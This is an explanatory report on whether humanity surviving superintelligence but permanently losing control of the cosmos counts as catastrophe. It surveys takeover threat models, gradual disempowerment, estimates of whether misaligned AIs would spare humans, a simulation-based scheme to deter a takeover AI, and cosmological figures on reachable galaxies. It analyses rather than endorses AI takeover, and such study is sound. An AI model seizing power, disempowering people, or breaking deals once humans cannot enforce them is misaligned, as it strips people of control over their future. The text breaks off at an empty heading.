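# Is It a Catastrophe if Humanity Survives Superintelligence but Permanently Loses Influence over the Cosmos?

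## The outcome in question and why people disagree about it

Permanent human disempowerment is a possible future in which humanity survives the arrival of AI far more capable than itself but never again has real power over what happens in the universe. In the simplest version, humans live around one star. They are healthy, they live for centuries or much longer, and nothing threatens them. Superintelligent AIs settle the rest of the reachable universe and decide everything that happens there, including what to build, which minds to create, and what to use the matter for. The humans have no say in this and no way of ever getting one.

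Some people who think about the long-run future regard this outcome as a catastrophe, perhaps nearly as bad as extinction. Others would be delighted with it. They disagree partly because they have different values and partly because they use the same words for different futures.

### The terms

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans, alone or together, at nearly every intellectual task. Even a superintelligence could not go everywhere, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than anything launched from Earth could follow. The reachable universe is the region that a civilisation leaving Earth now could ever get to, and the cosmic endowment is the matter and energy there that it could use. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an online reference entry, counts the endowment as all the stars that probes from present-day Earth could reach before the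 expansion takes those stars over the horizon.

It is less obvious whose possessions should count as humanity's. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the phrase "future of humanity" for everything that grows out of modern human civilisation. In a million years that might include few or no biological humans and many minds that were never human. Nesov excludes AIs with alien aims, unless the future of humanity would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of itself. The human share, written *s*, is the fraction of the cosmic endowment that the future of humanity controls. If humanity and its descendants fill the reachable universe, *s* is 1. If they hold one star while AIs outside humanity's future hold some four billion galaxies, *s* is zero to about twenty decimal places.

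Permanent disempowerment, finally, means that humanity survives but can never again gain more than a small part of the cosmic endowment or steer how the rest is used. This definition covers both property and influence, while other writers have focused on influence alone. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 draft on how humans might lose power even to AIs that accept being switched off, defines it as humanity losing any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation. A reader of the draft asked which civilisation that meant. A person can have autonomy without running the world, and a state can be sovereign without ruling its neighbours. By the reader's standard, humans who held a tenth of the galaxies and governed themselves would not be disempowered, even if the AIs ignored them everywhere else. Conversely, humans who owned only the solar system but had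 a binding vote on what the AIs did beyond it would have few resources but still be very powerful. Both groups differ from the humans around their one star, who have neither the resources nor the vote.

Another reader of the same draft complained that "disempowerment" suggests the loss of a control that humanity has never had. In a liberal democracy, a majority of citizens cannot reliably get a particular company to turn off a particular data centre. That seems right, and it is why the word "permanent" is so important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might end or cripple civilisation, rates human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Humanity is permanently disempowered only if its score is low and it has lost, for good, every realistic means of raising it. Voters who fail to close a data centre this year do not meet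 that condition, because they can organise and try again.

The single star is a simplification, because Nesov thinks there may be no human region of space at all. Humanity might instead run as computation spread through the AIs' infrastructure, with its share measured in computing power. On his account, life inside that share need not be dull or stunted, because a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity around has no reason to do so badly. It could even leave problems unsolved so that people have something worth struggling with. But the share would limit growth, since someone who wanted to develop, over a very long life, into a mind as strong as the leading AIs would need more matter than the whole human allotment contains. A small allotment also means an earlier end in the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and usable energy runs low.

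### Neighbouring futures

Surviving without influence differs from extinction, though the literature sometimes blurs the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the permanent loss of human agency as a broad event that can overlap with extinction, and the disempowerment of surviving humans as the form that is distinct from it. This report concerns only the case in which humans survive, so arguments about the horror of everyone dying do not automatically apply.

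The word "disempowerment" also tends to make people picture something like *The Matrix*, with humans farmed in pods, or the helpless passengers of *WALL-E*. Futures of mass suffering or forced alteration of human minds would be terrible for reasons unrelated to who owns distant galaxies. Nesov expects them to be much less likely than plain disempowerment, because treating humans decently within a small allotment would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, while a large allotment would take matter it could use for its own ends. Even if that forecast is wrong, a future in which humans are disempowered but comfortable needs to be judged separately.

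Rule by a few humans is different from humanity losing the cosmos. If a dictator, or a few thousand owners of AI companies, controlled the entire reachable universe, the human share *s* would be close to 1, since the people in charge belong to the future of humanity, yet nearly every individual human would be powerless. The epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the arrival of advanced AI goes unusually well, contains a milder version of this outcome. As *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* describes it, the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and there is a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by the standards of 2026. That essay objects to the arrangement as unjust among humans, but humanity does not lose the cosmos under it. Rule by a few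 humans can still lead to that loss, and the 2025 draft describes a path on which power first becomes concentrated among a few humans, who then pass it to AIs.

The hardest case to classify is a handover that humans choose. Some people, often called successionists, would welcome AIs as heirs. If humanity as a whole thought the matter through and endorsed certain AIs as its successors, Nesov's definition would count those AIs as part of the future of humanity, and *s* could be high with no biological humans in charge. But not every voluntary transfer would qualify. The draft describes people who give up their ability to shut AIs down because they have grown fond of them or believe the AIs have a moral right to continue, and a ruler who does so because he would rather leave power to a trusted machine than to a human rival. These people act willingly, but they haven't asked the rest of humanity,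 and some might regret the decision if they understood it better. Judging whether a future is disempowering therefore requires knowing both who holds the resources and, if AIs hold them, whether humans would stand by those AIs. The second question is partly one of value.

### One future under two descriptions

Nesov has pointed out that "humanity survives" and "humanity is doomed to permanent disempowerment" can describe the same outcome, though the first sounds much better. The wording matters because people quote each other probabilities of "doom" and may not mean the same outcomes by it.

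In a comment, he gave rough guesses that show how much an estimate of doom depends on what the word covers. He put extinction at about 20%, a future in which humanity gets a significant part of the cosmic endowment at about 2%, and futures that warp human life against people's wishes at perhaps 1%. That leaves roughly 77% for permanent disempowerment. Someone who accepted all of these numbers could report a 21% chance of doom by leaving out the disempowered survivors, or a 98% chance by counting them. These are one person's guesses and deserve little weight. The ambiguity does not depend on them, though it is largest when disempowerment takes up most of the probability.

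It also distorts arguments. In *Levels of Doom*, another 2025 essay, Nesov notes that people who warn of extinction often hear that AIs would probably keep some humans around. That may be true, but it doesn't answer a warning about disempowerment. People who argue for a much better future, in which humans can grow without a limit on how much they matter, hear that comfortable disempowerment would be about as good and is far more likely. He observes that many people today feel both disempowered and all right.

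Disempowerment also comes in degrees, which Nesov calls slight, moderate and strong. It is slight when AIs outside humanity's future take a real portion of the cosmic endowment but humanity keeps most of what it might have had. It is moderate when humanity keeps less than that but more than a trivial portion, and strong when it gets only a trivial portion, as in the one-star picture. Nesov gives no numbers, but a future with *s* at 0.9 would presumably count as slight. Hardly anyone would call that doom, as Nesov came to accept after readers pressed him. The unqualified phrase is best kept for the strong degree, because judging a world where humanity owns nine tenths of everything tells us little about a world where it owns one star.

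People who agree on the terms still disagree about the baseline. A common reaction is that it is absurd to class "we did not get billions of galaxies" with everybody dying, since nobody owns those galaxies now and most people judge a future by whether it is better or worse than the present. Nesov answers that humanity is the only known claimant to them, so until someone builds a rival, a large part of the cosmic endowment is humanity's to lose. Critics reply that humans might never have gone anyway. They might have found the journey too expensive, lost interest, or died out first. The one-star future, with long lives and no more disease, is an enormous improvement on today but nearly a total loss compared with what humanity could have become.

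### Where the worry came from

The idea that humanity could survive and still suffer the worst kind of disaster is older than today's AI systems. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Only one of his four types of disaster requires extinction. In another, which he called a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises and then drifts, slowly and irreversibly, until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree. It is debatable whether the one-star future fits his definition, partly because the AIs would also be Earth-originating intelligent life.

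For a long time the standard story about AI was a sudden seizure of power. In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, described a slower route to existential catastrophe, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit as AI takes over the work. This route requires no hostile AI and no single breakthrough. How quickly humans lose power is a separate question from whether they can get it back. A sudden takeover could also end in permanent disempowerment, and a gradual loss could in principle be reversible.

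Within five hours of Kulveit's post on *Gradual Disempowerment* at the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected, asking whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people now regret that. Nesov's essays of the same year shifted attention from how humanity might lose power to the outcome itself. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) named permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as a near-term catastrophe to avoid, but did not treat either as all that matters about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) continues the debate about how the loss might happen. It criticises two of the gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, and finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

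### What the verdict depends on

People disagree partly about whether the comfortable one-star future could last. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the default course of events and long human survival under it as unlikely. If that is correct, the one-star future is mostly a stage on the way to extinction. So it matters how humans would survive without power, and in particular why AIs that could use the Sun's matter would leave it alone. Their reason would also suggest what they care about, and therefore what they might do with the rest of the cosmos.

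People also disagree about the size of the loss, which depends on how much the cosmic endowment contains and how small *s* would be, and about whether anything could later reverse it. A thousand years of powerlessness followed by a recovery would be very different from powerlessness until the last stars go out.

Even if people agreed on all of that, they would still disagree about who has lost anything. Most of the people who might have lived in a human-settled cosmos would never exist. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, the absence of these people can outweigh almost anything that happens to the survivors. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing.

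The AIs' civilisation may also have value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a future in which a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as humans have conserved giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, but it stipulates that the AI's future has near-zero value. If the AIs' galaxies were instead full of happy and interesting minds, it would be much less clear that the outcome was a catastrophe. Barnett's impartial argument depends on possibilities like this.

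Finally, powerlessness might be bad in itself, even if life is pleasant. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) grants that the loss would be very bad for a unified "humanity", but points out that almost every individual already lives under decisions that others make, and suggests that most people might notice little change. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that people could keep real authority over their own choices even in a world that a superintelligence runs, much as their decisions are still human even though the laws of physics govern everything they do. A commenter on that essay doubted this, because people who can always defer to an AI may stop developing the skills they need to run their own lives.

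## How humans could survive and still lose power

AI systems might seize power from humans and then spare them. Or humans might gradually hand over the work, the money and the decisions until they have nothing left that anyone needs. Either way, they would live at the discretion of AIs that could take what little they still have. The usual explanation for why the AIs would spare humans but keep nearly everything for themselves is that keeping humans alive would use a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources, while giving them a real share of the cosmos would use vastly more.

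### A takeover that spares people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers how humans could lose power suddenly. He supposes that misaligned AIs (ones that flagrantly go against their developers' intentions and answer to no other humans) seize effectively all power. Some people may die in the struggle. The AIs then expand industry fast enough to boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for materials. Greenblatt expects this expansion to kill everyone as a by-product if the AIs have no motive at all to keep humans alive.

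An AI with some motive to spare people could do so and still expand into space. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt sketched a scenario in which the AIs build at full speed until they have enough industry to make shelters. They move everyone inside, pausing the buildup if the environment is about to become deadly, and then continue building. He thinks this would delay them by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. A few decades later, they could give humans a star using far less than 10⁻²⁰ of their resources. The people in this scenario survive, but they have no army or industry and live where the AIs put them.

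### A gradual loss

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose power without anyone seizing it. It starts with why large institutions serve people fairly well today. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and labour's share has been about 60% for over a century. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what firms make, so the economy mostly produces things that people want. Voters and campaigners help to steer it, but people also have a lot of influence simply because nothing works without them.

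AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that dependence. Firms that insist on human staff and human oversight lose business to firms that don't. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, so producers respond less to what they want. Strikes also become less effective, because firms can replace the strikers with AI. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so people could feel better off shortly before they lose their economic importance.

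Governments change in a similar way. They have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate people and listen to them. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines might be less responsive still. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft the laws and explain what the laws meant. Culture loses a safeguard as well. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them. Ideas that spread among AIs could survive even if they ruined people.

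Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them.

The paper distinguishes two end points. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, through investments or state payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and energy, because AIs outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they need.

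Secure property rights would not prevent a relative loss of power. Suppose humans begin by owning everything, their wealth doubles every ten years, and the economy doubles every year. After thirty years people are eight times richer, but the economy is a billion times larger, and they own less than a hundred-millionth of it. These growth rates are invented, and an investor whose holdings grew as fast as the economy would keep the same share forever. But people spend part of their wealth on living, while AIs that owned property could reinvest nearly all of theirs. AIs that were paid for their work would also have an income that humans no longer had.

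Kulveit and colleagues think the gradual route could end in extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources by global standards. Eight billion people need a great deal of farmland, which matters while the whole economy is on one planet but would matter little once it covers many stars. The greatest danger would therefore come early, when AIs are strong enough to take humans' resources and still have few enough of their own to want them. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov also places the main risk of extinction in the transition, before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

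### Why survival is cheap and power is not

Greenblatt estimates that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach if they kept humans physically alive through the expansion. Most of that loss would come from delay, because galaxies move out of reach while the AIs wait. Protecting the Earth's environment would sacrifice more than putting people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digitised minds running on computers, might sacrifice a trillionth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the same range, a billionth to a trillionth, for what an AI could gain by killing humans. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies spend far more than that on many minor causes.

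Suppose the AIs would give up a fraction *w* of everything they could have for the sake of humans. If *w* is much below a billionth, humans may die as the AIs expand. If it is a millionth or a ten-thousandth, humans live but have almost nothing by cosmic standards. They get half the universe only if *w* is about a half. With some four billion galaxies in reach, the AIs would have to give up at most about four for humans to survive, and two billion for an equal split. So humans would survive without power across an enormous range of weak concern for them.

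That doesn't show that the AIs will have any concern for humans. Nesov thinks they might pick it up from training on human writing, or from partly successful attempts at alignment. He compares this to how humans probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk.

Greenblatt estimated about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else would compensate them. He thought such a small motive would have about a 20% chance of failing to save people in practice, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and is enough. He also estimated about a 30% chance that the motive would be strong enough for AIs to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. These estimates imply about a 55% chance that the motive exists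 but is weaker than that.

A small motive to keep humans alive could fail for several reasons. The AIs might be impatient and care about a month's delay far more than its long-run effects would justify. They might never get around to a very minor priority, as human organisations often don't. Or they might be racing each other. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' delay makes almost no difference to AIs as a group, but it could decide which of two rivals wins.

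### Would slight concern lead to any help?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, criticized a cruder version of the argument that AIs would spare humanity because doing so would take few of their resources. Some optimists say the solar system is so large that AIs would have no use for the Earth. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence could surround the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. Leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

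He also rejects the hope that humans could pay for their sunlight through trade. Under comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trading even if one is better at producing everything, but this doesn't guarantee that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land. After cars arrived, owners did not always find it worthwhile to feed their horses.

This is a good reply to people who rely on the size of the solar system alone. It is much weaker against an argument that starts from AIs caring slightly about humans, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that his point is narrow. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. Likewise, if a superintelligence wanted humans to live, the size of the solar system would barely matter, because all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

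Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, argues similarly in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it would not need to choose between them. He says that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives great capability and reflection, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for the pair's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because its good behaviour may have causes that never lead it to set aside resources for anyone.

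A commenter on Greenblatt's notes explained how an AI could care slightly about humans and still leave them nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. Similarly, an AI might like a world with humans in it but prefer another use for every block of matter.

Another reader, on Redwood Research's blog, made up a consistent set of values that could lead to the one-star future. An AI loses 1 point for every living human it kills. It gains 10 points for each star it gives to humans and 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose 8 billion points by killing eight billion people, as many as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it will give up one solar system to avoid killing them. But it will never give them a second star, because it gains a hundred times as much from using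 that star itself.

In the same example, if sparing humans delayed the expansion enough to lose a single galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the AI would lose 100 trillion points by sparing them, so it would kill everyone, even though one galaxy is less than a billionth of the total. Human survival therefore depends on the AI's concern for people growing with its wealth, so that it will give up a billionth of its resources even when that amounts to a galaxy or more.

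Greenblatt says he has this sort of concern in mind. He notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, and that they wouldn't kill aliens for their matter when leaving them alone took so few resources. His critics answer that humans think this way because they are bad at grasping large quantities, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be. That seems too quick, since people can refuse to kill for gain without misjudging quantities. But this refusal could easily be peculiar to human morality. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. The reader who made up the point values gave only a 1% chance that AIs would get preferences of that kind from training.

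An AI could also care about something resembling humans rather than humans themselves. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about such a thing and then build an optimised imitation of humans, which he does not count as survival.

### Payment from someone else

Greenblatt relies more on trade than on kindness. Another civilisation might offer the AIs something in return for keeping humans alive. The AIs might meet these aliens in space, or they might take part in acausal trade. In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict the other's reasoning.

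David Matolcsi proposed a concrete version of the idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity solves alignment and settles much of the universe, it would run many simulations of civilisations about to build advanced AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If the AI takes over in the simulation but commits itself to leaving the humans on Earth alone, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. If it harms the humans, it gets at best a computer to run on.

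Suppose an AI has really taken over but can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, and it assigns probability *p* to being simulated. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one planet if it isn't. If it values planets equally, it should spare the Earth whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The AI has to commit to this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is simulated.

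Soares had already objected to schemes like this because human success may now be so unlikely that hardly any successful civilisations exist to contribute. He estimated that if success depended on 75 independent coin flips, the winners could give up everything they had and still struggle to secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi answers that reasonable odds two hundred years ago would be enough, even if the odds are poor today, because civilisations that branched off then could also contribute.

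One of Greenblatt's critics suggested that alien buyers might prefer frozen humans, uploads, or a pleasant zoo, and that living humans left to run their own affairs are an oddly specific thing to pay for. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something humans consider as bad as death. Assuming that AIs care about such trades and nobody pays more for a different outcome, he estimated about a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for them to keep humans alive.

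Even a successful trade would leave humans without power. Soares argued that nobody can get an AI to give up half a universe by offering it less than that in return. Matolcsi agrees, so he asks for only one planet. He concedes that if value grows in proportion to resources, keeping only the Earth would still be a huge tragedy.

### Is there a stable middle?

A commenter on Nesov's essay called survival without power a very fragile equilibrium, because AIs that valued humans a little less would use the resources for something else, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power. In a 2026 exchange, another reader similarly told Nesov that AIs kind enough not to kill people would also respect their wishes about long lives and the cosmos, so the future should tend towards either extinction or utopia.

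Humans could survive and still lose power partly because survival requires so little. A value of *w* can be a million times larger than survival requires and still amount to a thousandth of the universe. A better explanation is that sparing people and sharing with them are different kinds of kindness. Most people would never kill their neighbours to get their house, but wouldn't give them half their income either. One commenter on Soares's essay expects AIs trained on human culture to acquire a similar respect for the boundaries of minds that already exist. Such AIs wouldn't create humans if there were none, but they would avoid harming the ones they found, though those humans might end up in a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe. Nesov told his 2026 critic that AIs are on course to become strange artificial humans, about as aligned with us as people are with one another. He does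 not expect them to give humans even 1% of the future just for having been here first.

AIs might care about what people want as well as whether they live, and some people want galaxies. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that AIs would have motives strong enough to spend more than a thousandth of the cosmic endowment, or about four million galaxies, on people. If the AIs spent those resources on human wishes, people could end up with far more than one star. But the AIs might spend only what it took to keep people safe.

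Humans who saw this coming might try to bargain for a larger share while they still had something to offer. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page on the book's website, warns that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour such a deal, because humans could no longer punish it for breaking it. It would need its own motive to keep the deal, just as it would need one to spare humans.

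AIs that took power might also kill humans because humans are dangerous. A species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter objected that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with keeping the human alive. That is convincing for AIs with a finished industrial base, but less so for weaker AIs in the first weeks after a takeover, when human armies and rival laboratories might still be able to stop them. Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would have more reason to kill. He takes some comfort from how human coups usually kill only a small part of the population, but coup leaders generally want a population to rule, and AIs wouldn't need one.

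John Clark Levin made a related objection in a reply to Greenblatt. He argued that humans would resist desperately rather than wait in shelters while the oceans boiled, and that their resistance would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compared this to aircraft accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison works best as an argument that futures in which about half of humanity dies are unlikely. An AI strong enough to prevent any resistance could still disempower everyone and kill very few.

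### What dominant species have done

The nearest thing to a precedent is what happened to other species when humans, a much more capable one, appeared. Zach Freitas-Groff collected figures on this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). About half of megafauna species, the largest animals, went extinct in the millennia after humans reached them. On current trends, about 16% of mammal species will be extinct within a hundred years. Humans now use about half of the world's land, and monitored wildlife populations have fallen by 69% on average since 1970. So most mammal species have survived humanity so far, but in smaller numbers and on the land people leave them.

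Freitas-Groff does not apply these rates directly to AI. The other great apes are also unusually intelligent and have caused no known extinctions, so some of the estimates spread the human record over all eight great ape species, or over about 450 primates. Combining all the historical comparisons gives average estimates of 0.03% to 4% for human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070, and of 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that such AI would control. The gap between these ranges is weak evidence that humanity would survive without power, because it comes from comparisons that are much less like a superintelligence than a newly dominant species is, such as asteroids for extinction and governments and automated work for control. For newly dominant species, the averages over fifty years are 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for control of resources.

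Humanity's record with other species can also be read more hopefully. Nesov observes that the species now in danger are those costly to preserve or whose decline people struggle to notice and coordinate against. Farm animals suffer because people have a use for them, and a mature superintelligence would have no such use for humans. Another participant in the discussion noted that if AIs spent the same fraction of their resources on humans as people spend on endangered species, that would be enough for humans to survive.

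Horses are perhaps the best comparison. Soares says that their numbers fell dramatically once cars replaced them, and that those that remain are here because some people enjoy having them. The survival of the species did not help the horses that were slaughtered for glue.

### How likely people think it is

All the published probabilities are personal judgements, held tentatively by the people who gave them. One commenter on Soares's essay estimated the chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover at 50%, and later edited it to 20%.

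Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15%, AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them for 4%, and the takeover itself for 5%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about a third of people die, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone now alive. He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to 35%.

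| Estimate | Condition | Extinction | Survival without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, 2025 | AI development continues on its current path and soon succeeds | 20% | about 77% |
| Nesov, 2026 | none stated | 15–30% | about 63–77% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | misaligned AIs take over | about 25% | about 75% |
| Levin, in reply to Greenblatt | none stated | 29%, including a few survivors kept as if in a zoo | no separate figure |

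The 75% for Greenblatt is what remains after subtracting the probability of extinction, since a takeover as he defines it leaves humans without power. It includes futures in which billions die first.

Levin's figures are harder to compare. Besides the 29%, Levin gives 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. Levin then puts expected deaths given takeover at about 89%, far above Greenblatt's half. That figure follows if only the 29% and 8% outcomes count as takeovers and the 8% outcome kills half of all people on average. But a takeover that hurt almost nobody would belong in the 63%, along with futures in which humans stay in charge. Levin's forecast therefore has no separate probability for the comfortable one-star future, and the 89% appears to leave it out.

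Nesov disagrees with others mainly about what happens if there is no takeover. He gave his 2026 figures in an exchange with someone who put the chance of misaligned takeover at about 40% and otherwise did not expect humans to lose power, except to successors they had chosen. Combining that 40% with Greenblatt's three-in-four estimate gives about a 30% chance that humans survive without power, less than half of Nesov's figure. Nesov thinks AIs could end up with nearly everything through lawful trade and growth. He asks whether each person eventually gets at least a star, or the equivalent in computing power, and does not think it matters whether the AIs got the rest legally.

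## How much of the universe is at stake

If every person alive got a star, humanity would hold only about one fifty-billionth of the stars a civilisation from Earth could reach. That fraction depends on how far a civilisation can travel as the universe expands and how many stars are within that range.

### Why the reachable universe is finite

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that fills empty space, is accelerating the expansion. As a result, a signal sent today will never reach some galaxies, although it would eventually reach all of them in a universe of fixed size. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) works out how this limits travel under the standard cosmological model, which treats dark energy as constant.

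Ord calculates that nothing leaving Earth now can ever reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light years, so we could affect less than 5% of the galaxies in it. The limit exists because space is expanding. On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance and stays the same as space grows, a ray of light leaving Earth crosses one light year in its first year. Once distances have doubled, a year's travel covers only half a light year of the map, and after another doubling only a quarter. In the long run, distances will double about every 12 billion years. If they were already doing so, the ray would cover 12/ln 2, or about 17.3, billion light years of the map even if it travelled forever. Ord's figure is lower because space currently grows by a somewhat larger percentage each year than it will later.

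Gravity holds some galaxies together despite the expansion of the universe. The Milky Way and 54 others form the Local Group, which will stay together while everything outside it recedes. Other groups and clusters will also stay together, but they will drift away from one another. On the map, the boundary of the reachable region moves inward by about a light year every year. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group will remain inside it, so a civilisation that waited until then could settle only 55 galaxies.

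### Four billion galaxies or twenty billion

Nesov's figure of 4 billion reachable galaxies comes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which examines whether a civilisation could settle other galaxies using only machines that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. In their design, automated factories take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work takes about 31 years even if it starts with one square kilometre of panels. The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can copy itself from asteroid material and build whatever else the settlers need.

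A probe is easier to speed up than to slow down, because the guns that launch it stay behind, while the fuel for braking has to travel with it. Carrying that fuel limits how fast the probe can go.

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Probe mass | Greatest distance | Galaxies in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
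| 80% | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

The fusion version needs the most energy, about six hours of the Sun's output. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the same launch would require 11,400 years of that output, which is still short compared with the journey.

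Ord gets about 17.5 billion reachable galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion. His figure is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because he includes fainter galaxies. They took their density of galaxies from *A Map of the Universe* (Gott and colleagues, 2005), which estimated that the observable universe contains 170 billion bright galaxies. Ord used a later survey that included fainter ones and got 400 billion. He also counts every galaxy that light could reach, while Armstrong and Sandberg's probes lose speed as they coast through expanding space and stop at 13.3 billion light years. The first difference multiplies the total by about 2.4 and the second by about 1.9, which together account for the gap.

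The amount of matter within reach depends heavily on speed, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance. Ord calculates that a craft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed. So 4 billion galaxies is a reasonable figure for very fast probes but far too high for slow ones.

### A star each

Suppose there are 4 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, or 4 × 10²⁰ stars. One star is 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of the total. If each of the 8 billion people alive got one star, the human share *s* would be 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The same fraction of the Earth's land would be about 3,000 square metres, less than half a football pitch, shared by everyone. A share of one billionth would be 400 billion stars, or 50 for each living person.

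A star like the Sun gives off about 30 trillion times as much power as all of humanity now controls, so someone with 50 such stars would be richer than any emperor or billionaire in history. But the AIs would still have 99.9999999% of the cosmic endowment.

The figure of 100 billion stars per galaxy is a round-number assumption. If the true number is ten times higher, giving each person one star would take a tenth of the share calculated above, and a billionth of the endowment would give everyone ten times as many stars. Gott and colleagues' totals work out to about 350 billion stars per bright galaxy. Ord gives only a range for the whole reachable universe, from 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, partly because galaxies vary so much in size.

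| Assumption | Total stars | Share if each person has one star | Stars per person if *s* is a billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion galaxies, 10 billion stars each | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 |
| 4 billion galaxies, 100 billion stars each | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50 |
| 4 billion galaxies, 1 trillion stars each | 4 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 500 |
| Ord, low end | 10²¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 125 |
| Ord, high end | 10²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 12,500 |

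Giving each person one star would take a negligible share of the stars in every row. The figures are based on dividing the stars among people alive today, so each person would get fewer if the population grew.

### What delay costs

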